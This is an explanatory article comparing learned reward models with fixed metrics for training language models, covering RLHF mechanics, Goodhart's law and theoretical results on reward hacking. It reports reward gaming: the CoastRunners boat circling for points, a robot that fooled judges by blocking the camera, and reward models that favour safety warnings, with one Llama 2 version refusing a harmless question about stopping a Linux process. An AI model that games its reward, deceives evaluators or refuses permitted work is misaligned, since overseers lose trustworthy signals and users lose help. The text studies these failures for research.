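# Training on a learned reward instead of a fixed metric

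## Fixed metrics, learned rewards and how a score trains a model

A language model first learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then train it further so that its answers, summaries or translations are good and not merely plausible. They can train it to imitate examples that people wrote. They can also have the model write its own texts, score each one for quality, and adjust the model to make high-scoring texts more likely.

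The score used to train a model can come from a fixed metric or a learned reward. A fixed metric is computed by a written rule and does not learn from data. Examples include the number of words a summary shares with a human-written one and the number of tests a program passes. For a learned reward, developers collect human judgements, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and use its predictions as the score. When the training method is reinforcement learning, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both kinds of score are proxies. Developers want a summary that serves its reader, and neither a count of shared words nor a prediction of somebody's preference measures exactly that. Researchers use the term reward misspecification for the difference between the score and what developers want.

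One reason to train on a score, even though every score is a proxy, is that it can be designed to reflect differences in quality that imitation ignores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of models that summarise Reddit posts, points out that imitation makes no distinction between an important error, such as a made-up fact, and an unimportant one, such as the choice between two synonyms. Imitation also pushes the model to copy the bad human examples along with the good.

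### From a score to a trained model

Researchers call the model under training the policy. It is a rule that assigns, for each prompt, a probability to every possible output. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities by trial and error. The policy produces some outputs, the score rates each of them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, reduces the adjustment to a product of two terms, which for a whole output looks like this:

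Δθ ∝ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the output, θ the policy's parameters and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to y. The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely. The advantage A is the score of y minus a baseline, so outputs that score above the baseline become more likely and those that score below it become less likely.

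Suppose four outputs to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A common baseline for each output is the average score of the other three. Subtracting this baseline from each score gives advantages of about +0.37, −0.17, +0.10 and −0.30. The update pushes the policy to make the output that scored 0.7 much more likely, the one that scored 0.5 slightly more likely, and the other two less likely. Training repeats this over many thousands of prompts. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm of this family that also restrains how much the policy changes in a single update.

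This procedure uses only the score's value, so it doesn't matter where the score came from. The score need not be a smooth function, or even one that anyone can write down. A developer can replace a word-overlap rule with a reward model without changing the rest of the program. It also means that human opinion affects the policy only through the score. If the score is wrong about some output, no other part of the update corrects it.

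Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use a score. It samples n outputs from the model for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. From the four outputs above, it would keep the one that scored 0.7. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but it requires generating n outputs to get one. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the selected outputs, a procedure called rejection sampling. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the outputs, so doubling every score doesn't affect which one it keeps, whereas in reinforcement learning the size of the gaps between scores also matters.

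### ROUGE and BLEU

The fixed metrics with the longest record in language tasks are BLEU (2002), used for machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), used mostly for summaries. Both compare a candidate text with one or more human-written references.

ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the candidate and reference share. Precision (P) is the fraction of the candidate's words that match, recall (R) is the fraction of the reference's words that match, and the F-score combines them as 2PR / (P + R). ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

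BLEU measures precision, the share of the candidate's single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four that occur in the reference. It calculates a separate share for each of the four lengths and takes their geometric mean. Since a very short candidate could have high precision, BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, exp(1 − r/c), when the candidate's length c is below the reference's length r. It normally pools the counts over a whole test set, because a single short sentence often has no matching run of four and so scores zero.

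The reference "the dog did not bite the man" has seven words. The candidate "the dog did bite the man" has six, and all six match. Its precision is 6/6 and its recall is 6/7, so its ROUGE-1 F-score is about 0.92. The candidate "the man was not bitten" has five words, and three of them match ("the", "man" and "not"). Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/7, so its F-score is 0.50. The table adds a third candidate and a simplified BLEU that uses only single words and word pairs.

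| Candidate | Agrees with the reference? | ROUGE-1 F-score | BLEU, words and pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog did bite the man | No, it states the opposite | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| the man was not bitten | Yes | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| the man did not bite the dog | No, it is a different claim | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The first candidate omits "not" and loses one matching word in seven, the same penalty as for omitting any other word. Paraphrasing the reference without changing its meaning lowers the score far more. The third candidate gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it contains exactly the reference's words, even though their order changes who bit whom. A policy trained on such a score gains more from predicting the reference's words than from getting the facts right.

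One contrived example is not enough to judge these metrics. Real candidates seldom differ by a single negation, and many such errors average out over a large test set, which is why researchers could use ROUGE and BLEU for years to rank systems. But the example does show what kind of error the metrics make, and a policy trained on these metrics can drift towards such errors without anyone intending it.

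### Fitting a reward model to choices

A reward model learns from examples of human judgement, usually choices between two outputs, and needs no reference text. Stiennon and colleagues showed people a Reddit post with two summaries, asked which was better, and released 64,832 such comparisons. Comparisons are useful because people find it easier to say which of two summaries they prefer than to write down the rule behind the preference.

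The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that is much older than language models. It assumes that every output has a hidden strength and that choices reflect the strengths with some noise. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

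where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To build the reward model, developers take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which would normally predict the next token, with one that produces a single number. They then fit it to the comparisons by minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

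If the model scores the chosen output 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the rejected output scores 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Each training step adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become more probable under the Bradley-Terry formula.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The size of a difference has meaning only as a prediction of which output people will choose. If one output scores 10 above another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 99.995% of the time, not that it is ten times as good. That prediction may rest on comparisons of texts very different from these two.

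Because the fitted model reads the whole text, it can pick up errors that a word count misses. Stiennon and colleagues altered summaries so that the people in them swapped roles, much as in "the man did not bite the dog", and their larger reward model preferred the original in about 97% of cases. What it has learned still depends on the comparisons it saw. As they acknowledge, a reward model has limited capacity and sees a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries. Outside that range its number is an extrapolation. (The same holds for learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET, which researchers trained on human ratings in order to evaluate text and which can also serve as rewards.)

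### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Developers therefore often charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. In RLHF the score that training actually raises is usually

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where π is the policy under training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to produce some text, the logarithm is about 3, and with β = 0.1 the text loses 0.3 from its reward. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

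Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It encourages variety, so the policy does not collapse onto one type of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are more reliable.

The effect of β is easiest to see in the policy that would maximise the penalised reward exactly. Lambert derives it:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

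with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. With β = 1, an extra point of reward makes an output 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and a text that was very rare at the start can take over if its score is high enough. The penalty has no means of telling a mistaken high score from a deserved one. It slows the approach to both, so a developer who raises β gives up some real improvement in exchange for some protection.

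Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026. He notes that many developers have turned it off entirely when training models on reasoning problems whose answers a program can check.

Best-of-n has no β, but its divergence from the starting model follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the rank of an output's score among all the outputs the model could give to the prompt, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If ties are negligible, u is uniform for a single draw and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n draws. This density is also the factor by which selection raises the probability of an output with rank u. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.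 This is 0.64 for best-of-4, 3.2 for best-of-64, and 6.6 for best-of-2048, the largest that Stiennon and colleagues tried.

Researchers often use KL divergence to gauge optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a policy is pushed to raise its score. It works well for comparing runs of one method but poorly for comparing different methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and PPO produced summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but that PPO had moved much further from the starting model. One of their most heavily optimised PPO policies had a KL divergence of about 250, which best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples to reach.

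### Goodhart's law, and two different questions about a score

Concern about maximising proxies is older than machine learning. Writing about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is looser: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

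Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected, although its original wording is easy to misread as a warning about coincidences. Similarly, when researchers report that a metric agrees with human judgement, the agreement is usually genuine, but it holds for outputs from models that nobody had trained to raise that metric. Training on the metric removes that condition. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several mechanisms behind the law and define overoptimisation as using a metric to the point where pushing further is ineffective or harmful. In work on reward models, the word usually means the stage at which the proxy still rises while true quality falls. If the policy reaches this stage by exploiting errors in the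 score instead of doing the task better, researchers call it reward hacking.

A score can therefore be good in two ways. It can have high fidelity, meaning that it agrees closely with people's ratings of a given set of outputs, or it can be a good optimisation target, meaning that training a model to maximise it produces good outputs. Researchers can measure fidelity from a file of texts and human ratings. To judge a score as an optimisation target, they have to train a model on it and then have people evaluate the outputs.

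A score can agree with people on almost every pair of outputs and still often select nonsense from a large sample. Suppose a score ranks outputs exactly as people do, except that it gives top marks to one kind of nonsense, which the starting model produces once in a thousand tries. The nonsense appears in only about 0.2% of random pairs, so the score agrees with people about 99.8% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 outputs returns nonsense in about 1% of cases, but picking from 1,000 returns it in 63%. A score with moderate errors everywhere but no such flaw would agree with people less often, yet could give better results when picking from 1,000.

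Fidelity also depends on which model produced the outputs. On pairs of summaries from models trained only by imitation, Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their human labellers about 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their two main reward models agreed with the labellers about 66% and 71% of the time on samples from one such model. On pairs from a policy trained with human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50% and the reward models' to 62%.

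So the learned reward had better fidelity on both sets. It was also a better optimisation target, up to a point. With best-of-n selection, summaries chosen using ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a substantially lower level of human preference, than those chosen using any of the reward models. But when the same team used PPO to optimise a policy heavily against an earlier version of its reward model, human preference rose at first, then fell below the model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

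## The arguments for learning the reward and for keeping a fixed rule

Both sides can cite these summarisation results. Researchers had worked out much of the argument a few years earlier on simulated robots and video games, where anyone watching can see when a score rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Recognising what nobody can define

The case for a learned reward has three premises:

1. For many tasks, people can recognise a good output even though they cannot write down what makes it good.
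2. A written rule covers only what its author thought of, and training will find outputs that satisfy the rule but miss its purpose.
3. A model fitted to enough human judgements can predict what people would say about outputs that the author of a rule did not foresee.

The conclusion is that for these tasks developers should train on a learned reward.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to teach a backflip to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The robot started by moving at random. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned to predict these choices by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of its predicted rewards over each clip. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy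 to raise the predicted reward, and the person compared clips of the policy's latest attempts. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

The team also spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints the result:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 height + 0.1 vel_act + 0.05 backslide)

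The formula rewards the robot for rotating backwards, and gives a larger reward if it is high up, driving its joints hard and travelling backwards. It has no term for landing upright. The robot trained on it did flip, but OpenAI called the movement "a lot less elegant". The comparison was informal. The same team wrote both rewards and judged the results, and a specialist with more time might have found a better formula.

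The team also tried the method on tasks that already had a written reward, which they hid from the policy. With 700 human comparisons, the method did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as training on the written reward. Results on seven Atari video games were more mixed. In Qbert, the policy trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

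The information a reward model receives also affects what it can learn. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), Hopper learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons. Training with a reward model that scored each moment without reference to earlier ones did not produce the backflip, because recognising a double flip requires counting rotations.

### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the usual example of a rule that leaves something out, the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers trained a policy on the points, assuming that these would reflect progress in the race. The policy learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went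 the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, which means rewarding a policy for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. These extra rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning they depend only on the change in some measure of progress. If the boat gained points for getting closer to the finish and lost them for moving away, a full circle would earn it no net points. So the boat race is evidence against that particular scoring rule, and a better one would have removed the reason to circle. Still, the researchers did not foresee the problem, even though the rule was simple enough to state in a sentence.

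OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. In the same post, it warned that a reward computed by a neural network could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. An agent could therefore exploit a learned reward too, and the flaw would be harder to find by reading the reward than one in a fixed rule.

### Reward modelling as a research programme

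In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research programme on the method. They proposed to separate learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. The programme depends on two assumptions: that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

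In support of the assumption about intentions, Leike and colleagues observe that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning has captured other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. An image classifier is useful if it is right about ordinary photographs, but a reward model needs to be more robust, because training pushes the policy toward any inputs the reward model overrates. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that inputs designed to fool a neural network often succeed, and they call the question of whether better reward models can overcome such gaming in practice possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

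The assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one has support from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the answer comes with an explanation.

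Some outputs are too long or technical for a person to judge alone, and one proposal is to train assistant models to help. A person judging a novel, for example, could have one model summarise the plot and another check the grammar. People would train these assistants on learned rewards too, but on easier tasks. It was an open question whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate from one stage to the next.

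### What a fixed rule has in its favour

A unit test needs only computing time, gives the same result on the same program every time, and is readable by anyone. Even the backflip formula has this last advantage, because a reader can see before training starts that it has no term for landing. Nobody can list what a reward model leaves out by reading its parameters.

Flattery and appearances also do not affect a fixed rule. OpenAI describes an experiment in which people judged a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to grasp it. A perfect model of those people's judgements would have rewarded the trick too. A rule can also include facts that a judge cannot see. The standard robotics tasks penalise large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because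 viewers cannot see torque in a video.

Reward models add their own errors to those of their judges. Lambert and Calandra report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models typically agree with at most 60–75% of the human choices held back from their training. Some of that gap may be disagreement among people, so the figure does not measure how often the model is wrong. The objection is that nobody knows where its errors are. Lambert and Calandra argue that developers tend to assume a model is improving as long as its reward is rising, and that policies exploit phrases that the reward model overvalues, such as safety warnings. They cite a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

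The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued for fixed rules in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, quoted in Willison (2025). He wrote that training on automatically verifiable rewards, as in maths and code puzzles, had become a major new stage of language-model development, with DeepSeek's R1 as his example. He described these rewards as objective and impossible to game, so developers can train on them for much longer. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes a more general law that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it.

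Verifiable rewards can be gamed, as the points in CoastRunners were, even though they were an objective reward computed by a program. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about rewards that a program can check, mentions one that climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. A more defensible claim for these rewards is that a developer who discovers such a fault can find the responsible line of code and change it.

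The argument also applies only where someone can write a good rule. One of Wei's conditions for a verifiable task is that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka observed that developers were applying verifiable rewards mainly to maths and code. Karpathy himself had asked, in an earlier passage that Willison quotes, how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke.

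### Rewards from the environment

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to human judgement on different grounds. They call the usual human feedback "prejudgement" because an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. They argue that a policy trained this way cannot discover strategies that its judges underrate, so the judges' understanding limits how well it can perform. Silver and Sutton would instead use grounded rewards, which come from the environment after the policy has acted. A health assistant's reward could draw on the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results.

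Move 37 in a famous Go game, played by the program AlphaGo, illustrates the objection. Leike and colleagues recall that no human would have recommended the move, and that it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A reward model trained on experts' opinions of single moves would probably have scored it low, while a rule that counts only wins would have given it full credit.

But this objection is to judging before the results are known, so it applies less to people who see them. Silver and Sutton count a person's report that a cake was tasty as a grounded reward, and prefer it to an expert's opinion of the recipe. Christiano's judges likewise watched what the robot did and didn't have to approve a plan. The objection is strongest where the judge sees the consequences late or not at all, as with medical advice or a long computer program.

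Coming from the world doesn't make a grounded signal safe either. Silver and Sutton's examples include profit and "likes", and a policy could raise either in ways that nobody wants. They suggest that a neural network could choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal, and that developers could keep adjusting the network according to how satisfied the user is. This would be a learned reward whose inputs are measurements. Silver and Sutton expect that such adjustments could often correct a bad reward before it did serious damage, but concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

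### A written reward as evidence

A designer can also write a rule without asking the machine to take it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what its author wants, to be read in light of the situations the author had in mind. They assume that

P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is the value, according to the true goal, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The number β expresses how good the author is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true goal, given the reward that the author wrote.

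Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on training maps that contain only dirt and grass, and never thinks of lava. Suppose the true value of crossing a square of lava could be −10, 0 or +10. Her reward produces equally good behaviour on the training maps in all three cases, so it provides no evidence about which value is right. The researchers have the robot plan for the worst case among the plausible goals, so it goes around the lava unless the detour would reduce its reward by more than 10.

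In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also worked well in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The researchers obtained the reward for this version by fitting a linear model to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain. That model is in effect a small learned reward, so the same caution could apply to a reward model's scores for unfamiliar outputs.

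Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. They also acknowledge that their method requires a list of possible goals that includes something close to the true one, and that it assumes the designer's mistakes follow a simple pattern. The goals they used were simple weighted sums. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and then inferring one goal from all of them. Neither paper addresses a task like summarization, for which even listing the possible goals would be difficult.

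### Limiting the pressure

Another compromise is to accept an imperfect proxy, fixed or learned, and limit how much training optimises it. In a passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy says developers cannot run RLHF for long because the model soon learns to game the reward model. The KL penalty also limits optimisation, and Lambert and Calandra list constrained optimisation among the partial remedies for overoptimisation. Developers hope that a policy that stays close to its starting model can gain much of the available improvement before it reaches the proxy's worst errors.

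Such a limit works only if the starting model is already close to what people want. It suits a language model that can write a passable summary, but it would have been useless for the backflip, because Hopper began with random movements and nothing near them resembled a flip. A limit would also tend to rule out discoveries like AlphaGo's move. To decide where to set it, the developer needs some check on quality other than the proxy.

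Christiano and colleagues let the policy move far from its starting point and kept asking people about its new behaviour. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning, a policy playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies. Fresh comparisons let people correct errors in the learned reward that the policy has begun to exploit. But they take people's time throughout training, and they don't help when those people are fooled, as the grasping robot's judges were.

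### Where evidence could decide

Some of the disagreement is about how much of a task a program can check. The case for a learned reward is weak for formal proofs, because a program can check nearly everything about them. A program can check almost nothing about a joke, so the alternative to a learned reward is a proxy as crude as word overlap. Most requests to a language model fall somewhere between these two cases.

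Where both kinds of score are available, researchers could test the two positions by training copies of the same model on each score, increasing the optimization pressure in steps, and having people compare the outputs. Supporters of learned rewards expect people to prefer the policy trained on the reward model over a wide range of pressures, and they expect larger reward models or new comparisons to widen that range. Supporters of fixed rules expect the quality of that policy's outputs to peak early and then fall, while training on a good rule can continue much longer without this decline.

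That experiment uses people's preferences as the standard, and the grasping robot is a reason to doubt that standard. If people consistently choose outputs that look right over outputs that are right, a more accurate reward model will reproduce the mistake more faithfully. To find out whether they do, researchers need tasks whose correct answers they can establish without relying on the judges.

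## What theory says about maximising an imperfect score

Theorists assume that every output has a true quality, whether or not anyone can measure it, and work out what happens to that quality when training maximises a different score. The result depends more on which outputs the score's errors affect than on the average size of those errors.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures behind Goodhart's law into four kinds, which often occur together.

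Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals true quality plus random error, so the outputs with the highest scores tend to have errors in their favour as well as good quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better players on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and quality no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary winds may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its highest readings are a poor guide to storm damage, and tests on ordinary days would not reveal the problem. Similarly, a reward model fitted to ordinary summaries can misjudge unusual ones produced during training, even if it passes tests on ordinary summaries.

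In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. For example, a teacher can inflate students' grades without improving their learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example for reward models. Long answers may be better on average only because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model could learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and a policy trained on it would write longer answers that are no more informative.

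Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In a story that may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In training, the policy could be the agent that manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, but warned that the curves they had fitted to overoptimisation might not hold for stronger models.

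### Why noise alone does not make quality fall

The regressional case has an exact formula. Let the proxy be M = X + Z, where X is true quality and Z is error. Assume that both are normally distributed with mean zero and that they are independent. Define

λ = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

and split quality into two parts, X = λM + R, where R is whatever λM leaves out. The covariance of R and M is Var(X) − λ(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so selecting outputs by M leaves the average of R at zero. It follows that

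average true gain = average proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. If the error's variance is nine times as large, a tenth of the gain is. This fraction is positive and stays the same however strong the selection, so quality rises whenever the score does and never reaches a peak. Overoptimisation requires errors that either are not normal or depend on the quality of the output.

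### A more faithful score that is worse to maximise

Two invented proxies show how much this matters. Let true quality X be standard normal. Proxy A is X plus independent standard normal noise. It has a correlation of about 0.71 with X and ranks 75% of random pairs correctly.

Proxy B is a numerical version of the score described earlier, which is perfect except that it overrates one kind of nonsense. B equals the true quality, X, on 999 outputs in 1,000. On the remaining one, X is −3 and B is 10. The average of X times B is 0.999 − 0.030 = 0.969, and the variances of X and B are 1.008 and 1.099, so the correlation is about 0.969/√(1.008 × 1.099) = 0.92. B also ranks about 99.8% of pairs correctly, so it is the much better score by any ordinary measure of fidelity.

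We can now use each proxy for best-of-n selection. The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54. A's scores have a standard deviation of √2, so its winning score averages 2.18. By the regressional formula, half of that is true quality, which averages 1.09. The highest of 1,000 draws averages 3.24, which gives an average winning score of 4.58 and an average true quality of 2.29.

With B, the result depends on whether the sample contains a flawed output. Ten draws contain none with probability 0.999¹⁰ = 0.990, and then B picks the best output. Otherwise it picks a flawed one. The average true quality is

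0.990 × 1.54 + 0.010 × (−3) ≈ 1.49

With 1,000 draws, the probability of no flawed output is only 0.368, so the average is

0.368 × 3.24 + 0.632 × (−3) ≈ −0.70

| Selection | Score with A | True quality with A | Score with B | True quality with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.62 | 1.49 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.22 | 1.98 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.51 | −0.70 |

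B is the better target under light selection. With B, true quality peaks at about 2.0 between best-of-50 and best-of-100, drops below A's before best-of-200, and is worse than a single random draw by best-of-1,000. The score rises throughout, so the decline can't be detected from the score alone.

The flaw does this damage because B scores the flawed outputs above all others. If B gave them 1 instead of 10, a sample of 1,000 would almost always contain higher-scoring outputs without the flaw, and the flaw would hardly matter. Either score in the example could be a learned reward or a fixed metric. B, for instance, could be a reward model with a blind spot or a test suite that a program can pass by a trick.

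### Proxies that can never mislead

A developer might hope to find an imperfect proxy that has no such reversals. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is nearly impossible if the standard is strict. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy earns under each function. A proxy is unhackable if no such pair exists, so that raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

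Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't choose rooms at random, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic above the other two rooms combined, which are worth twice as much.

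Even the safe proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy scores the first robot higher, at 1 against 0.9, but the second has the higher true value, at 1.9 against 1. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If the available policies include all small variations on some policy, then a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains such variations.

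A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that situation. If these frequencies are treated as the coordinates of a point, each reward function has a direction in which the average reward rises fastest. Unless two reward functions share that direction, some small step increases the average reward under one and decreases it under the other.

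The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A language model with a length limit fits these assumptions if the situation is the text so far. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of hackability is the weak point, because it counts a reversal of any size, even one between two policies that training would never visit. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "cannot be safely optimized", but they also note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking and that developers have usually avoided hacking in practice.

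### Where the fall begins

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why quality often rises before it falls. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. At first, training on the proxy moves the policy through the interior in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both rewards increase. When the policy reaches a face, it can no longer go straight on, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

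An invented example shows how the true reward can rise and then fall while the proxy keeps rising. Suppose an answer can have x units of polish and y units of correctness, and a unit of correctness takes twice as much effort as a unit of polish, so that x + 2y can be at most 3. The true reward is y, but the proxy is x + y. Starting from zero, the steepest route up the proxy raises both equally until the effort runs out at x = 1, y = 1. From there the policy can raise the proxy only by trading correctness for polish, and it ends at x = 3, y = 0. The proxy has gone from 0 to 2 to 3, and the true reward from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

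Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. If the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's reward vector

In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the proxy's vector (1, 1) has length 1.41, so the threshold is 1. The proxy rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the first leg and by only 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops training exactly at the turn.

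Stopping at the turn would have given up a third of the available reward if the proxy had been correct all along. In small artificial environments such as grids and random mazes of states, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Their rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee does not hold if the true angle is larger than θ. For a language model, the space has a coordinate for each combination of a possible text and a token that could follow it, and a developer could only estimate the angle, perhaps from expert judgements of a sample.

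### Low test error and high regret

A more familiar measure of a learned reward's accuracy is its error on held-out data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied how this error relates to regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy. They proved that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a policy trained on the reward model can still have high regret. They found similar problems when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

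Suppose the reward model's average error on the test distribution is ε, and that neither the trained policy nor the best policy produces any output more than C times as often as it appears in the test data. The reward model's average error on each policy's outputs is then at most Cε. The trained policy gets at least as much predicted reward as the best one, so its regret is at most 2Cε.

A low ε is reassuring if C is small, but maximisation can make C very large. For example, proxy B is wrong by 13 on one output in 1,000, so its average error is 0.013. A policy that maximises B produces only those flawed outputs, which makes them 1,000 times as frequent and raises the average error to 13.

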